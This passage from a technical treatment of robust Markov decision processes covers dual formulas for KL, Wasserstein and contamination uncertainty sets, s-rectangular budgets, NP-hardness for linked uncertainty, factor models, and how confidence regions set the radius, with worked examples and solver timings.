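The right-hand side is smallest at $p=q_\lambda$, where the divergence is zero. Every $\lambda$ therefore yields the lower bound $-\lambda\log Z(\lambda)-\lambda\rho$.

The best of these bounds is exact. As $\lambda$ falls from infinity towards zero, the divergence of $q_\lambda$ from $\bar p$ rises continuously from 0 to $\log(1/\bar p_{\min})$, where $\bar p_{\min}$ is the nominal probability of the least valuable next state that $\bar p$ allows. If $\rho$ is below that limit, some $\lambda$ makes the divergence exactly $\rho$. Then $q_\lambda$ lies in the ball, the bracket is zero, and the mean under $q_\lambda$ equals the bound. If $\rho$ is at or above the limit, the adversary can put all probability on that least valuable state, and the bound approaches its value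 as $\lambda$ goes to zero. Hence

$$\min_{\mathrm{KL}(p\|\bar p)\le\rho}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')=\sup_{\lambda>0}\Big\{-\lambda\log\sum_{s'}\bar p(s')\,e^{-v(s')/\lambda}-\lambda\rho\Big\}.$$

The expression in braces is concave in $\lambda$, so bisection finds its maximum, and each trial value of $\lambda$ requires one pass over the next states. In the example, the best $\lambda$ is very close to 20, where $Z=0.7255$ and the bound is $6.418-0.4=6.018$. The worst-case distribution multiplies the nominal probabilities by $e^{-0.5}$, $e^{-0.3}$ and 1 and rescales them to sum to 1, so probability shifts smoothly towards the less valuable states.

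The KL result is close to the chi-square result because the KL divergence is about half the chi-square distance for small deviations, and the KL radius of 0.02 is half the chi-square radius of 0.04. Exchanging the two distributions in the KL divergence gives the Burg entropy, $\sum\bar p\log(\bar p/p)$. If $\bar p$ is the observed frequencies, a Burg ball contains the distributions under which the data are not much less likely than under $\bar p$. The worst-case mean over a Burg ball of radius 0.02 is 6.00.

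### Wasserstein and contamination sets

The shapes so far do not account for how the next states relate to each other. A Wasserstein ball does, using a distance $d(s',t)$ between states. When the adversary moves probability from $s'$ to $t$, the amount moved times $d(s',t)$ counts toward the ball's radius. In a grid world, for instance, moving probability to a neighbouring cell uses less of the radius than moving the same amount across the map. How meaningful the resulting guarantee is depends on the choice of $d$.

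A price $\lambda$ per unit of cost again simplifies the problem. For a given price, the adversary can decide separately for each next state $s'$ where to send its probability, which gives

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\sum_{s'}\bar p(s')\,\min_{t}\big[v(t)+\lambda\,d(s',t)\big]-\lambda\rho\Big\}.$$

Suppose the three states of the example lie on a line in order of value, one unit apart. Moving probability from the middle state to the worst lowers the mean by 6 per unit of distance. Moving it from the best state lowers the mean by 4 per unit of distance if it goes to the middle and 5 if it goes to the worst. The adversary therefore shifts 0.1 from the middle state to the worst and leaves the best state unchanged, which gives a mean of 6.2. The optimal $\lambda$ is 6. Each trial value of $\lambda$ requires comparing every next state with every possible destination, so a step takes on the order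 of $n^2$ operations, compared with about $n\log n$ for the $L_1$ step.

*Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) applies a general form of this dual, due to Blanchet and Murthy, to finite-horizon problems with a separate ball for each state and action. In 2017, Yang used duality for a related model, in which the transition probabilities are random and their distribution is only partly known, and left the resulting max-min problem to general convex programming. Because that approach may be intractable, Grand-Clément and Kroer's *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDP* (2020) instead uses gradient-type steps that take little computation.

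Contamination sets have the simplest step of all. With probability $1-\rho$ the nominal model holds, and with probability $\rho$ the adversary picks the next state, so the worst-case mean is

$$(1-\rho)\sum_{s'}\bar p(s')\,v(s')+\rho\min_{s'}v(s').$$

A sweep needs to find the minimum only once. Kumar and colleagues' version, in an appendix, subtracts the maximum value where this formula adds the minimum. In the example, $\rho=0.1$ gives $0.9\times6.8+0=6.12$.

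This simplicity depends on the strong assumption that the adversary intervenes equally often whatever the decision maker does. If $\rho$ is the same everywhere, the last term adds the same constant to the value of every action. The robust policy is then the best policy for the nominal model with the smaller discount factor $\gamma(1-\rho)$. In the machine example, running fast is best for every discount factor, so no amount of contamination would make the operator slow down. A contamination set therefore suits interruptions that nobody can influence, but is a poor model of actions that are themselves risky.

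### Next states that the nominal model excludes

Now suppose the nominal probabilities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, with the 0 on the worst state. The nominal mean is 8.4. With the radii from the table, the worst-case mean is 7.4 for the $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ balls, 7.69 for the $L_2$ ball, 7.8 for the Wasserstein ball and 7.56 for the contamination set. All of these sets let the adversary move some probability to the worst state. The KL and chi-square balls do not, so their worst-case means, about 8.0 here, cannot fall below 6 at any radius.

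Both definitions divide by $\bar p(s')$, so any positive probability on a next state with $\bar p(s')=0$ makes the distance infinite. For the Burg entropy, whether the distance is infinite depends on a convention, because its formula has no term for such a state.

A KL ball also restricts the probabilities of rare next states, but less severely. If a next state has a nominal probability of 0.001, its probability can rise to about 0.012 in a KL ball of radius 0.02, compared with 0.101 in an $L_1$ ball of radius 0.2.

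This matters most when the nominal model comes from data. A transition that never occurred in fifty trials gets an estimate of zero, and a KL or chi-square ball then excludes every model in which it can occur. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover that transition, even if it would be disastrous. One remedy is to give every conceivable next state a small positive nominal probability before building the ball, though the last example shows that the worst-case probability will stay small if the radius is small.

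There is also a good argument for ruling out some transitions, because an unrestricted $L_1$ ball lets the adversary put probability on a transition from any state to the worst state in the whole process. In a grid world, a robot could jump from any cell into a distant pit. Kumar and colleagues call such moves forbidden transitions and add the constraint that a nominal probability of zero stays zero. The constraint should apply to zeros that follow from physics or the rules of a game, but probably not to zeros that only reflect a short data record.

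### One budget for all actions in a state

An sa-rectangular set lets the adversary use the full radius on every action at once. An s-rectangular set can instead give it a single budget $\kappa$ for the whole state,

$$\sum_a d\big(p_a,\bar p_a\big)\le\kappa,$$

where $p_a$ is the next-state distribution after action $a$ and $d$ is one of the measures above. The adversary then has to divide its budget, so the guarantee is less cautious, but the best policy may have to randomize.

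We can add a second action to the example that leads to the same three next states with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so its mean is 6.4. The adversary has a total $L_1$ budget of 0.2 across both actions. Always choosing the first action guarantees 5.8, since the adversary can use the whole budget on it. Choosing each action half of the time has a nominal mean of 6.6. The adversary can lower one of the two action means by 1, which lowers the mean of the mixture by only 0.5, so the guarantee is 6.1.

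Finding such a mixture in general requires solving a max-min problem over randomized actions. Bisection on $\theta$ avoids the search over mixtures. By the minimax theorem, the value stays the same if the adversary moves first and the decision maker then picks the best single action. The value is therefore at most $\theta$ exactly when the adversary can push the means of all the actions down to $\theta$ or below using a total distance of at most $\kappa$. To check this, the update computes the smallest distance needed for each action and compares the sum with $\kappa$.

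In the example, lowering a mean by 1 uses 0.2, which is the whole budget. Lowering both actions to $\theta=5$ takes $0.36+0.28=0.64$, which exceeds the budget, so the value is above 5. Lowering them to $\theta=6.25$ takes $0.11+0.03=0.14$, which is within the budget, so the value is at most 6.25. Repeatedly halving the interval converges to 6.1, where the total is exactly 0.2.

Ho and colleagues first used such a bisection for weighted $L_1$ sets, with the homotopy method supplying the distances. Their speed-ups over a commercial solver, which reached four orders of magnitude, came partly from this faster step. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, extended the approach to any convex measure $d$ for which one can compute the smallest distance quickly. Each measure needs its own method:

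- For weighted $L_1$, the dual problem is to maximize a concave function of one variable, which consists of straight pieces and has at most $2n-3$ break points. The method sorts the break points and walks along them until the function stops rising.
- For KL, the smallest distance at which the mean falls to $\theta$ is the maximum over $\alpha\ge0$ of $-\theta\alpha-\log\sum\bar p\,e^{-\alpha v}$. This is the dual derived above with $\alpha=1/\lambda$ and the roles of radius and mean exchanged. Bisection solves it approximately, and the paper proves how small the error must be for the whole update to stay accurate. The Burg entropy has a similar one-variable form.
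- For weighted $L_2$, which includes chi-square, the method solves two linked equations. One of them does not involve $\theta$, so its solution serves every step of the outer bisection.

An ordinary sweep over $n$ states and $m$ actions takes on the order of $n^2m$ operations. Ignoring factors that depend on the required accuracy, the new methods take $n^2m\log n$ for weighted $L_1$, $n^2m\log m$ for KL and Burg, and $n^3m$ for weighted $L_2$. The homotopy approach takes $n^3m\log(nm)$, and general interior-point solvers take about $n^3m^3$ in practice.

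Ho and colleagues timed complete runs of robust value iteration on a single processor thread, with a discount factor of 0.99. They compared their methods with three commercial solvers and, for $L_1$, with the homotopy method. In the random problems, each action can lead to 30% of all states. Times are in seconds.

| Problem | New method | CPLEX | Gurobi | MOSEK | Homotopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
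| $L_1$, random, 100 states, 100 actions | 104 | 16,941 | 32,160 | 33,363 | 4,241 |
| $L_2$, random, 100 states, 100 actions | 590 | no result | 12,098 | 10,014 | does not apply |
| KL, random, 100 states, 10 actions | 160 | does not apply | does not apply | 11,914 | does not apply |
| Burg, random, 90 states, 10 actions | 47 | does not apply | does not apply | 3,593 | does not apply |
| $L_1$, Taxi benchmark | 560 | 7,870 | 10,059 | 33,971 | 31 |

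The gain over the commercial solvers ranges from about 14-fold to more than 300-fold in these rows. MOSEK, the only one of the three that handles the logarithms in KL and Burg sets directly, had numerical problems on the larger KL problems.

The new algorithm is about 40 times faster than the 2018 homotopy method on the largest random problem, but the homotopy method is faster on all 15 standard benchmarks, and 18 times faster on Taxi. This is probably because actions in these benchmarks usually lead to only a few next states, so the homotopy method's extra factor of $n$ hardly matters. The homotopy method is still the better choice for sparse problems with $L_1$ sets.

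Kumar and colleagues avoid bisection for $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ budgets by using the small-radius formulas, which also show how the best policy randomizes. With an $L_1$ budget, it gives equal probability to every action whose nominal value exceeds the guaranteed value, as in the example. With an $L_2$ budget, the probabilities are proportional to the excess. For the two actions above, an $L_2$ radius of 0.1 gives probabilities of 0.72 and 0.28 and a guarantee of 6.14. With an $L_\infty$ budget, the policy uses a single action, because a cap on the largest deviation does not force the adversary to divide its budget between actions.

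On random problems with 100 states and 20 actions, their sweeps for these three norms took between 1.1 and 2.1 times as long as ordinary ones. Other norms need a binary search, and for $p=10$ the s-rectangular sweep took 41 times as long. The speed depends on the radii being small enough to keep all probabilities positive, which is restrictive when an action has many possible next states. In the largest random problems of Ho and colleagues, each action has 30 possible next states with an average probability of 0.033, and the $L_1$ budget of 0.1 lets the adversary take 0.05 of probability from the best one, so the formulas would often fail.

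Even the 2026 algorithms cover only budgets that add up over actions. This excludes ellipsoids that tie the errors of different actions together, and models in which a few hidden factors determine all the transition probabilities in a state.

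## Uncertainty shared between states: hardness and the tractable exceptions

The methods described so far let the adversary choose the next-state distributions in each state independently of its choices elsewhere. In practice, states often share the same source of uncertainty. If nobody has measured how slippery a warehouse floor is, one unknown number affects how a robot moves from every position. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, give the example of a patient whose genetics influence how a disease progresses from every stage, so errors in the transition probabilities should be correlated.

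The usual response is to drop the links between the uncertainty in different states and solve the problem for the rectangular extension, the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one. The guarantee is still valid because the extension includes every kernel of the original set, but it can be far below the worst-case value over the original set.

### What dropping the link costs

Grand-Clément gives a two-state example in which a single unknown probability $p$, between 0 and 1, affects both states. In the first state, one action wins 1 with probability $1-p$ and nothing otherwise, and the other always loses 1. In the second state, the decision maker can pass and receive 0, or bet, winning 1 with probability $p$ and losing 1 otherwise. The discount factor is 0, so only the first reward counts, and the process starts in each state with probability 1/2.

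The first state poses no problem, since the first action is always better. If the decision maker bets with probability $b$ in the second state, the expected return is

$$\tfrac12\big[(1-p)+b\,(2p-1)\big].$$

This is $b/2$ at $p=1$ and $(1-b)/2$ at $p=0$, and the worst case is one of these two. The best choice is $b=\tfrac12$, which earns exactly 0.25 for every $p$, because raising $p$ lowers the return in the first state and raises the return from the bet by the same amount.

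In the rectangular extension, the adversary may use $p=1$ in the first state and $p=0$ in the second, which makes the return $-b/2$. The bet no longer insures against a high $p$ and only adds risk, so the best policy never bets and guarantees 0. That policy also guarantees 0 on the original set, so the decision maker gives up 0.25 by ignoring the link.

The same example shows that no single policy may be optimal from every starting distribution. If the process is certain to start in the second state, the best policy is to pass, because there is no other loss to insure against and betting half of the time could lose 0.5 on average. If the uncertainty set is compact, convex and rectangular, one stationary policy is optimal from every start, as in an ordinary Markov decision process.

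### Why memory helps

Linked uncertainty also makes remembering the past worthwhile, because a transition out of one state gives information about the others. Another of Grand-Clément's examples has two states. The next state is the first one with unknown probability $p$, which is the same for every current state and action. At each step the decision maker predicts whether the system will stay or move. The reward is 0 for a correct "stay", 1 for a correct "move", and −1 for a wrong prediction.

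The best stationary policy predicts "stay" with probability $\tfrac23$ and earns $-\tfrac13$ per step on average for every $p$. A policy with memory can play this way for two steps, note which state followed the first step, and always predict that state afterwards. Its average reward per step is then $-p(1-p)$, which is at least $-\tfrac14$. With a discount factor of 0.9, the guaranteed return rises from −3.33 to −2.66. The uncertainty set is convex here, and some stationary policy is always optimal when the set is convex, compact and rectangular, so the advantage of memory comes from the link between states.

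### Evaluating a single policy is already hard

A policy with memory is harder to find and to store, but a more basic obstacle is that computing even a fixed policy's worst-case return over a linked set is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Grand-Clément presents a proof, adapted from work by Goh and co-authors, that starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a route along the arrows of a graph can visit every node exactly once and return to its start. Nobody knows an efficient general method for solving it.

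Take a graph with $n$ nodes and make each node a state with a single action. The process starts at one node, which gives a reward of 1 for each period spent there, and all other nodes give 0. The uncertainty set contains every kernel that uses only the arrows of the graph and is doubly stochastic, which means that the probabilities coming into each node also sum to 1. This condition links the states, because the more probability one node sends to a neighbour, the less the other nodes can send there. The set is convex because it is described by linear equations and inequalities. The proof has four steps.

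1. Let $\tau$ be the number of steps until the process first returns to the start. Each return begins the same process afresh, so the expected return is $1/(1-\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}])$. The adversary wants to make $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]$ small.
2. Under a doubly stochastic kernel the process spends equal time, in the long run, at every node it can reach. The average return time therefore equals the number of reachable nodes, which is at most $n$. Since $\gamma^\tau$ is a convex function of $\tau$, Jensen's inequality gives $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]\ge\gamma^{\mathbb{E}[\tau]}\ge\gamma^n$. The return is at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, with equality only if the process always comes back after exactly $n$ steps.
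3. If the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, the adversary can follow it with certainty and attain this bound.
4. Conversely, suppose some kernel attains the bound. By a theorem of Birkhoff, a doubly stochastic kernel is a weighted average of permutations, each of which splits the nodes into separate loops. If one of these permutations had a loop through the start with fewer than $n$ nodes, the process would sometimes return early. The loop must therefore contain all $n$ nodes, which makes it a Hamiltonian cycle.

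Deciding whether the worst-case return is at most $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ thus decides whether the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle.

A small example has four nodes A, B, C and D, with arrows around the square from A to B to C to D and back to A, plus arrows from B to A and from D to C. With a discount factor of 0.9, following the square earns $1/(1-0.9^4)=2.91$. A kernel that chooses between the two arrows with equal probability at B and at D also returns to A after four steps on average, but it earns 3.13 because its return time varies. The rectangular extension drops the condition on incoming probabilities, so the adversary can send both B and D to C. The process then never returns to A, and the guarantee falls to 1, which is easy to compute but far below the true worst case.

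With only one action, evaluating the policy and finding the best guarantee are the same problem, so the proof covers both. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem's original 2013 result concerns evaluation. As *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) restates it, deciding whether the worst-case value of a stationary policy exceeds a given number is strongly NP-hard for non-rectangular sets described by linear inequalities. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even if all the numbers in the input are small. So unless P = NP, no algorithm can evaluate a policy to within $\epsilon$ in time polynomial in the input size and $\log(1/\epsilon)$, as value iteration does for rectangular sets with a fixed discount factor. Gradient methods can still search for good policies over non-rectangular sets, but they face this evaluation problem at every step.

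That result leaves open whether an approximate solution is easier to find. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) shows that, for any fixed discount factor $\gamma$, finding a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best is NP-hard for every $\epsilon$ below $\gamma^2/(2(2-\gamma))$. The proof uses a finite, sa-rectangular transition set and links only the costs, by having the adversary choose from a finite list of complete cost tables. Rectangular transitions therefore don't guarantee tractability if the costs are linked.

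*Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that finding the best deterministic policy is hard by reducing the set partition problem to it. That problem asks whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. In a version of the reduction with two models, each decision puts one number into the first or second group. The cost is the sum of the first group in one model and the sum of the second group in the other, so the worst-case cost is the larger sum. It can equal half the total only if an equal split exists. A randomized policy can always achieve an expected cost of half the total by putting each number in either group with probability one half, so this argument does not show that finding the best randomized policy is hard. For randomized policies, the paper shows that the problem can have local optima that are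 not global, so a method that improves the policy in small steps may get stuck.

### Factor models

Some linked sets have enough structure to avoid these difficulties. Goyal and Grand-Clément assume that a few underlying distributions, called factors, generate all transitions:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_i u_{sa}(i)\,w_i(s').$$

The coefficients $u_{sa}(i)$ are known and nonnegative, and they sum to 1 for each state and action. The factors $w_i$ are uncertain, and a change in one factor affects every state that uses it. In the medical example, a factor could be a typical pattern of disease progression that patients at several stages share to different degrees.

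Any uncertainty set fits the formula with one factor per state-action pair, so the formula alone is no restriction. The set becomes tractable if the adversary chooses each factor from its own set, independently of the other factors. Such sets are called r-rectangular, after the number $r$ of factors. Goyal and Grand-Clément show that these sets have an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, and that an efficient algorithm finds it. In experiments on two decision problems, their policy had better worst-case and nominal rewards than a robust policy from an s-rectangular set. They conclude that the factor model is "significantly less conservative" than earlier approaches.

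The link cannot be the reason, because the adversary would choose the same factors in every state even if it were free to vary them. Goyal and Grand-Clément assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action, so the adversary tries to minimize $\sum_i u_{sa}(i)\,(w_i\cdot v)$, where $w_i\cdot v$ is the average next-state value under factor $i$. The coefficients $u_{sa}(i)$ are never negative, so it does best to minimize each $w_i\cdot v$ separately, and the same factors are therefore worst for every state and action.

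Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use this argument to show that an r-rectangular set and its sa-rectangular extension give every stationary policy the same worst-case value when rewards do not depend on the next state. Grand-Clément's 2026 lecture notes prove it again and explain it intuitively by splitting each transition into two half-steps. The process first draws a factor with probabilities $u_{sa}(i)$, then draws the next state from that factor. The adversary acts only in the second half-step, so the model is an ordinary sa-rectangular process with $r$ additional states.

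The s-rectangular set in the experiments must therefore have differed from the factor set in some way besides lacking the link between states, probably in size. A factor model may still be useful because observations from many states can help estimate the same factor, which may justify a smaller set. A sweep of value iteration also needs one worst-case calculation per factor instead of one per state-action pair.

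If the reward does depend on the next state, the link matters, but the problem becomes intractable again. Grand-Clément, who credits ChatGPT with finding the proof, shows this for a single factor. Let the states be the nodes of a graph plus a separate starting state, and let every transition draw the next node from the same distribution $p$, which the adversary chooses. A move pays 0 if an edge connects the two nodes and 1 otherwise, and staying at a node also pays 1. To make successive draws likely to be connected, the adversary spreads $p$ evenly over the largest group of nodes that are all connected to each other. With a discount factor of one half, the worst-case return is exactly 1 divided by the size of that group. Finding this size is the clique problem, which is NP-hard.

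This dependence on the rewards also explains why factor models don't contradict a theorem of Grand-Clément and colleagues, which says that among compact convex sets only rectangular ones allow a robust Bellman equation for every possible reward. The equation needs one kernel that is worst in all states. When rewards depend on the next state, an outcome can be good for the decision maker in one state and bad in another, so the kernel that is worst in one may not be worst in the other. Otherwise, the adversary ranks the next states by the same values $v$ in every state, and a single choice of factors can be worst everywhere.

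Adding states does not get around the condition. In the two-state example, each reward could come from an extra state that the process enters one step later, so that no reward depends on the next state. With a positive discount factor, the shared $p$ would still guarantee $0.25\gamma$, compared with 0 for the rectangular extension. By the equality above, the enlarged example cannot be r-rectangular. So linked sets can improve guarantees even when rewards do not depend on the next state, but r-rectangular sets never do.

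Grand-Clément and colleagues also describe wider classes of uncertainty set for which the Bellman equation works when rewards do not depend on the next state. In a generalized rectangular set, both the factors and the coefficients may vary, provided that the adversary can choose the coefficients separately for each state. This class includes every s-rectangular set, every r-rectangular set, and mixed sets in which some states share factors and the rest are s-rectangular. A mixed set suits a modeller who believes that only part of the system has common causes. All these sets have the same worst-case values as their s-rectangular extensions, since the paper's definition of compatibility with dynamic programming requires this equality for every stationary policy, start and discount factor. A linked set that gives better guarantees than its extension therefore needs a different method.

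### A limited number of deviations

One such method keeps track of how much the adversary has already done. In the model that Mannor, Mebel and Xu called "lightning does not strike twice", the nominal kernel applies except at no more than $k$ steps, at which the adversary may pick another distribution from a rectangular set. The decision maker sees each deviation once it has happened. Let $V_j(s)$ be the guaranteed value in state $s$ when the adversary has $j$ deviations left. Then

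$$V_j(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min\Big\{\sum_{s'}\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_j(s'),\;\min_{p\in\mathcal U_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V_{j-1}(s')\Big\}\Big],$$

where $\bar P$ is the nominal kernel, and $V_0$ is the ordinary optimal value on $\bar P$. This is a Bellman equation over $k+1$ copies of the states, so the extra work is modest.

In the machine example from the first section, if a deviation raises the breakdown probability from its estimate to its highest plausible value, the guarantee falls gradually as the number of possible deviations grows.

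| Deviations left | Best speed | Guaranteed value in W |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fast | 84.75 |
| 1 | Fast | 83.22 |
| 2 | Fast | 81.90 |
| 3 | Slow | 81.34 |
| 4 | Slow | 80.97 |
| Unlimited | Slow | 77.98 |

The operator should run slow while the adversary has three or more deviations left and fast once it has two or fewer. With exactly three left, the adversary does best never to deviate, because a deviation would let the operator switch to fast and raise the value from 81.34 to 81.47. The operator has to keep track of only the number of deviations left, though the optimal policy is not stationary in the usual sense.

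Mannor, Mebel and Xu later generalized the idea to k-rectangular sets, for processes with a finite horizon in which no state occurs twice. The decision maker learns the adversary's choice in each state after leaving it, and past choices can limit the adversary's options in the remaining states. A set is k-rectangular if, for any group of remaining states, past choices can leave the adversary with at most $k$ different sets of options. An s-rectangular set has $k=1$, because past choices never affect later options, and a limit of $K$ deviations gives $k=K+1$. Adding the current set of options to the state makes dynamic programming valid and multiplies the number of states by at most $k$.

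Both models assume that the decision maker can see which distribution the adversary used. This is a strong assumption, because the decision maker usually observes only the next state. If the machine breaks down, the operator cannot tell whether the probability was 0.2 or 0.4, and so cannot keep the count of past deviations that the policy above requires. Grand-Clément also points out that some sets are k-rectangular only for a very large $k$, and that it is unclear how to extend the idea to infinite horizons.

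### Finite lists of models and shared budgets

Sometimes the uncertainty set consists of a few complete models, for instance from medical studies that disagree. Suppose there are two models, and one action leads to a good state in the first and a bad state in the second, while another action does the reverse. Both states lead back to the choice, and each visit to the good state gives a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, Grand-Clément's formulas for this example show that the best stationary policy, which picks each action half of the time, guarantees an expected return of 2.37. A policy with memory can try one action at random, see which model is right and reach the good state every time from then on, which guarantees 4.29.

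Only one state has uncertain transitions here, so the set is rectangular, but it is not convex. If the modeller also includes every mixture of the two models, the adversary can choose the even mixture, under which the first outcome reveals nothing. The guarantee then drops back to 2.37. Replacing a short list of models with a convex set that contains it can therefore lower the guarantee when the system soon reveals which model is true.

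Steimle, Kaufman and Denton studied such lists as multi-model Markov decision processes. They maximize a weighted average of a policy's returns across the models instead of its worst-case return. Finding the best policy for this objective is also NP-hard. The 2026 hardness result above covers the worst-case version, because its construction is equivalent to a finite list of complete models, each with its own costs and transitions.

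Recent work also considers norm balls with one radius for the whole kernel, which limits the total error across all states. The sets of the previous section gave each state or state-action pair its own radius. Suppose a process starts in one of two states with equal probability, and each leads to the three next states of the previous section's example. If each starting state has its own $L_1$ radius of 0.2, the mean falls from 6.8 to 5.8, as before. If both share a total of 0.2, the adversary can lower the overall mean only to 6.3.

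Such a ball is the union of many rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the total among the states and actions. For any fixed division, evaluating a policy is an ordinary rectangular problem, so evaluating it over the whole ball adds a search over divisions. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies these balls for general $L_p$ norms. It notes that non-rectangular sets lack the contracting Bellman operators that value iteration relies on, so even these simple shapes need specialized algorithms.

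## The size of the uncertainty set and what robustness costs

A larger uncertainty set is more likely to contain the true kernel, but it lowers the guaranteed return and can make the policy overcautious. The usual method is to choose the smallest radius at which the set contains the true kernel with a chosen probability, often 95%.

### From data to a radius

Suppose an action has $n$ possible next states, with true probabilities $p$, and $N$ independent trials give the observed frequencies $\hat p$. Weissman and co-authors proved in 2003 that

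$$\Pr\big(\|p-\hat p\|_1\ge\epsilon\big)\;\le\;(2^n-2)\,e^{-N\epsilon^2/2}.$$

The $L_1$ distance is twice the largest amount by which the frequency of any group of next states exceeds its probability. There are $2^n-2$ groups, excluding the empty and full ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, a given group's frequency exceeds its probability by $\epsilon/2$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2N(\epsilon/2)^2}=e^{-N\epsilon^2/2}$. Summing over the groups gives the result.

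A kernel has one such distribution for each state-action pair, and all of them should lie within their radii at once. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) therefore divides the permitted error probability $\delta$ equally among the pairs.

In the machine example there are two next states, so the factor $2^n-2$ is 2. Only the distributions for running fast and running slow are uncertain, so at 95% joint confidence each gets an error probability of 0.025. An upper limit $t$ above the estimated breakdown probability corresponds to an $L_1$ radius of $2t$, which requires $N=\log(80)/(2t^2)$ trials. For running fast, the limit of 0.4 is 0.2 above the estimate and requires 55 trials. For running slow, the limit of 0.1 is only 0.05 above the estimate and requires 877.

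Hoeffding's inequality holds for every true probability, including those near one half, where observed frequencies vary most, so it requires more data than necessary when events are rare. An exact binomial calculation supports the limit of 0.1 after about 200 runs, because if slow broke the machine with probability 0.1, the chance of ten or fewer breakdowns in 200 runs would be 0.8%.

The factor $2^n$ greatly increases the number of trials needed in larger models. With 100 states, 10 actions and 95% confidence, a radius of 0.2 takes 3,961 trials of every action in every state, or almost four million in total. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, show that most of these trials are unnecessary if the ranking of the next states by value is known in advance. Only the groups containing the best state, the best two, the best three and so on then affect the expected value.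 There are about $n$ of these groups instead of $2^n$, and the same radius takes 726 trials of every action in every state. Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, obtained tighter inequalities without assuming a known ranking.

### The percentile guarantee

Let $\hat{\mathcal U}$ be the set built from the data, $\hat\pi$ the robust policy for it and $\hat y=\min_{P\in\hat{\mathcal U}}R(\hat\pi,P)$ the promised return. If the true kernel $P^*$ lies in $\hat{\mathcal U}$, the promise holds, because it is the lowest return over the set. Therefore

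$$\Pr\big(R(\hat\pi,P^*)\ge\hat y\big)\;\ge\;\Pr\big(P^*\in\hat{\mathcal U}\big)\;\ge\;1-\delta.$$

The guarantee holds even though the same data determine both the policy and its guaranteed value, which would normally bias that value upwards. If the uncertainty set contains $P^*$, the worst-case value of every policy, including the one chosen from the data, is at most its value under $P^*$. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem gave a guarantee of this form in 2013 for confidence regions built from an observed history of the process.

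The meaning of the 95% depends on whether the set is frequentist or Bayesian. In the frequentist version, the kernel is fixed and the data are random, so the guarantee fails in at most 5% of repeated uses of the method. In the Bayesian version, the data are fixed, and the 95% is the operator's degree of belief, given a prior, that the guarantee holds for the actual kernel.

### The price on the machine

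Running slow lowers the robust operator's nominal value by 4% and raises the guarantee by 4.45. The next table shows how the choice changes with the amount of data, assuming the estimates stay at 0.2 and 0.05.

| Trials (fast, slow) | Limits on breakdown probability | Guarantee for fast | Guarantee for slow | Robust choice | Its value if the estimates are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 390 | 0.5, 0.125 | 68.97 | 76.40 | Slow | 81.34 |
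| 55, 877 | 0.4, 0.1 | 73.53 | 77.98 | Slow | 81.34 |
| 220, 3,506 | 0.3, 0.075 | 78.74 | 79.63 | Slow | 81.34 |
| 877, 14,023 | 0.25, 0.0625 | 81.63 | 80.47 | Fast | 84.75 |

As the limits widen, the guarantee falls steadily, but the nominal loss is either 0 or 3.41 because the operator has only two sensible policies. A low guarantee therefore doesn't mean that the policy has a large nominal loss.

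If slow's breakdown probability matches its estimate, slow is better only when fast's breakdown probability exceeds the earlier threshold of about 0.255. After 11 breakdowns in 55 fast runs, and with a prior that treats all probabilities as equally likely, there is about a 20% chance that it does. By choosing slow, the operator accepts a probable small loss to protect against a less likely larger one. Collecting more data may be better. If the operator tested fast 170 times instead of 55 and the estimate held, the upper limit on fast's breakdown probability would drop to about 0.314, and fast would guarantee as much as slow does.

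### Why confidence regions are too pessimistic

A rectangular set allows every state and action to be at its limit at once. Suppose a return is the sum of ten independent quantities, each estimated with a standard error of 1. Their errors partly cancel, so the true total is more than 5.2 below its estimate with probability 5%. A rectangular set with 95% joint confidence allows each quantity to be about 2.58 standard errors below its estimate. The adversary can lower all ten by that amount, so the worst-case total is 25.8 below its estimate.

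The guarantee can also hold when the set doesn't contain the true kernel. If the operator runs the machine slow, the return doesn't depend on how often running it fast would break it, so the guaranteed return of 77.98 still holds even if running fast breaks the machine every time. A confidence region protects every policy against every error, but the operator only needs a bound for the policy in use.

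Petrik and Russell make this precise. Let $\hat v$ be the robust value function of a policy, so that $\hat v$ equals its own worst-case one-step update. Suppose that, for this one $\hat v$, the update with the true kernel is at least as high in every state. Then $\hat v$ is at most its true update. Applying the true update repeatedly preserves this order and converges to the policy's true value, so $\hat v$ is a valid lower bound. It is enough that

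$$\min_{p\in\mathcal U_{s,a}}p\cdot\hat v\;\le\;p^*_{s,a}\cdot\hat v$$

for each state $s$ and the action $a$ that the policy takes there. A confidence region secures this inequality for all value functions simultaneously.

### Optimizing the percentile directly

What the operator wants is a high return with high confidence. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, write this as

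$$\max_\pi\max_y\Big\{y:\Pr\big(R(\pi,\tilde P)\ge y\big)\ge1-\delta\Big\},$$

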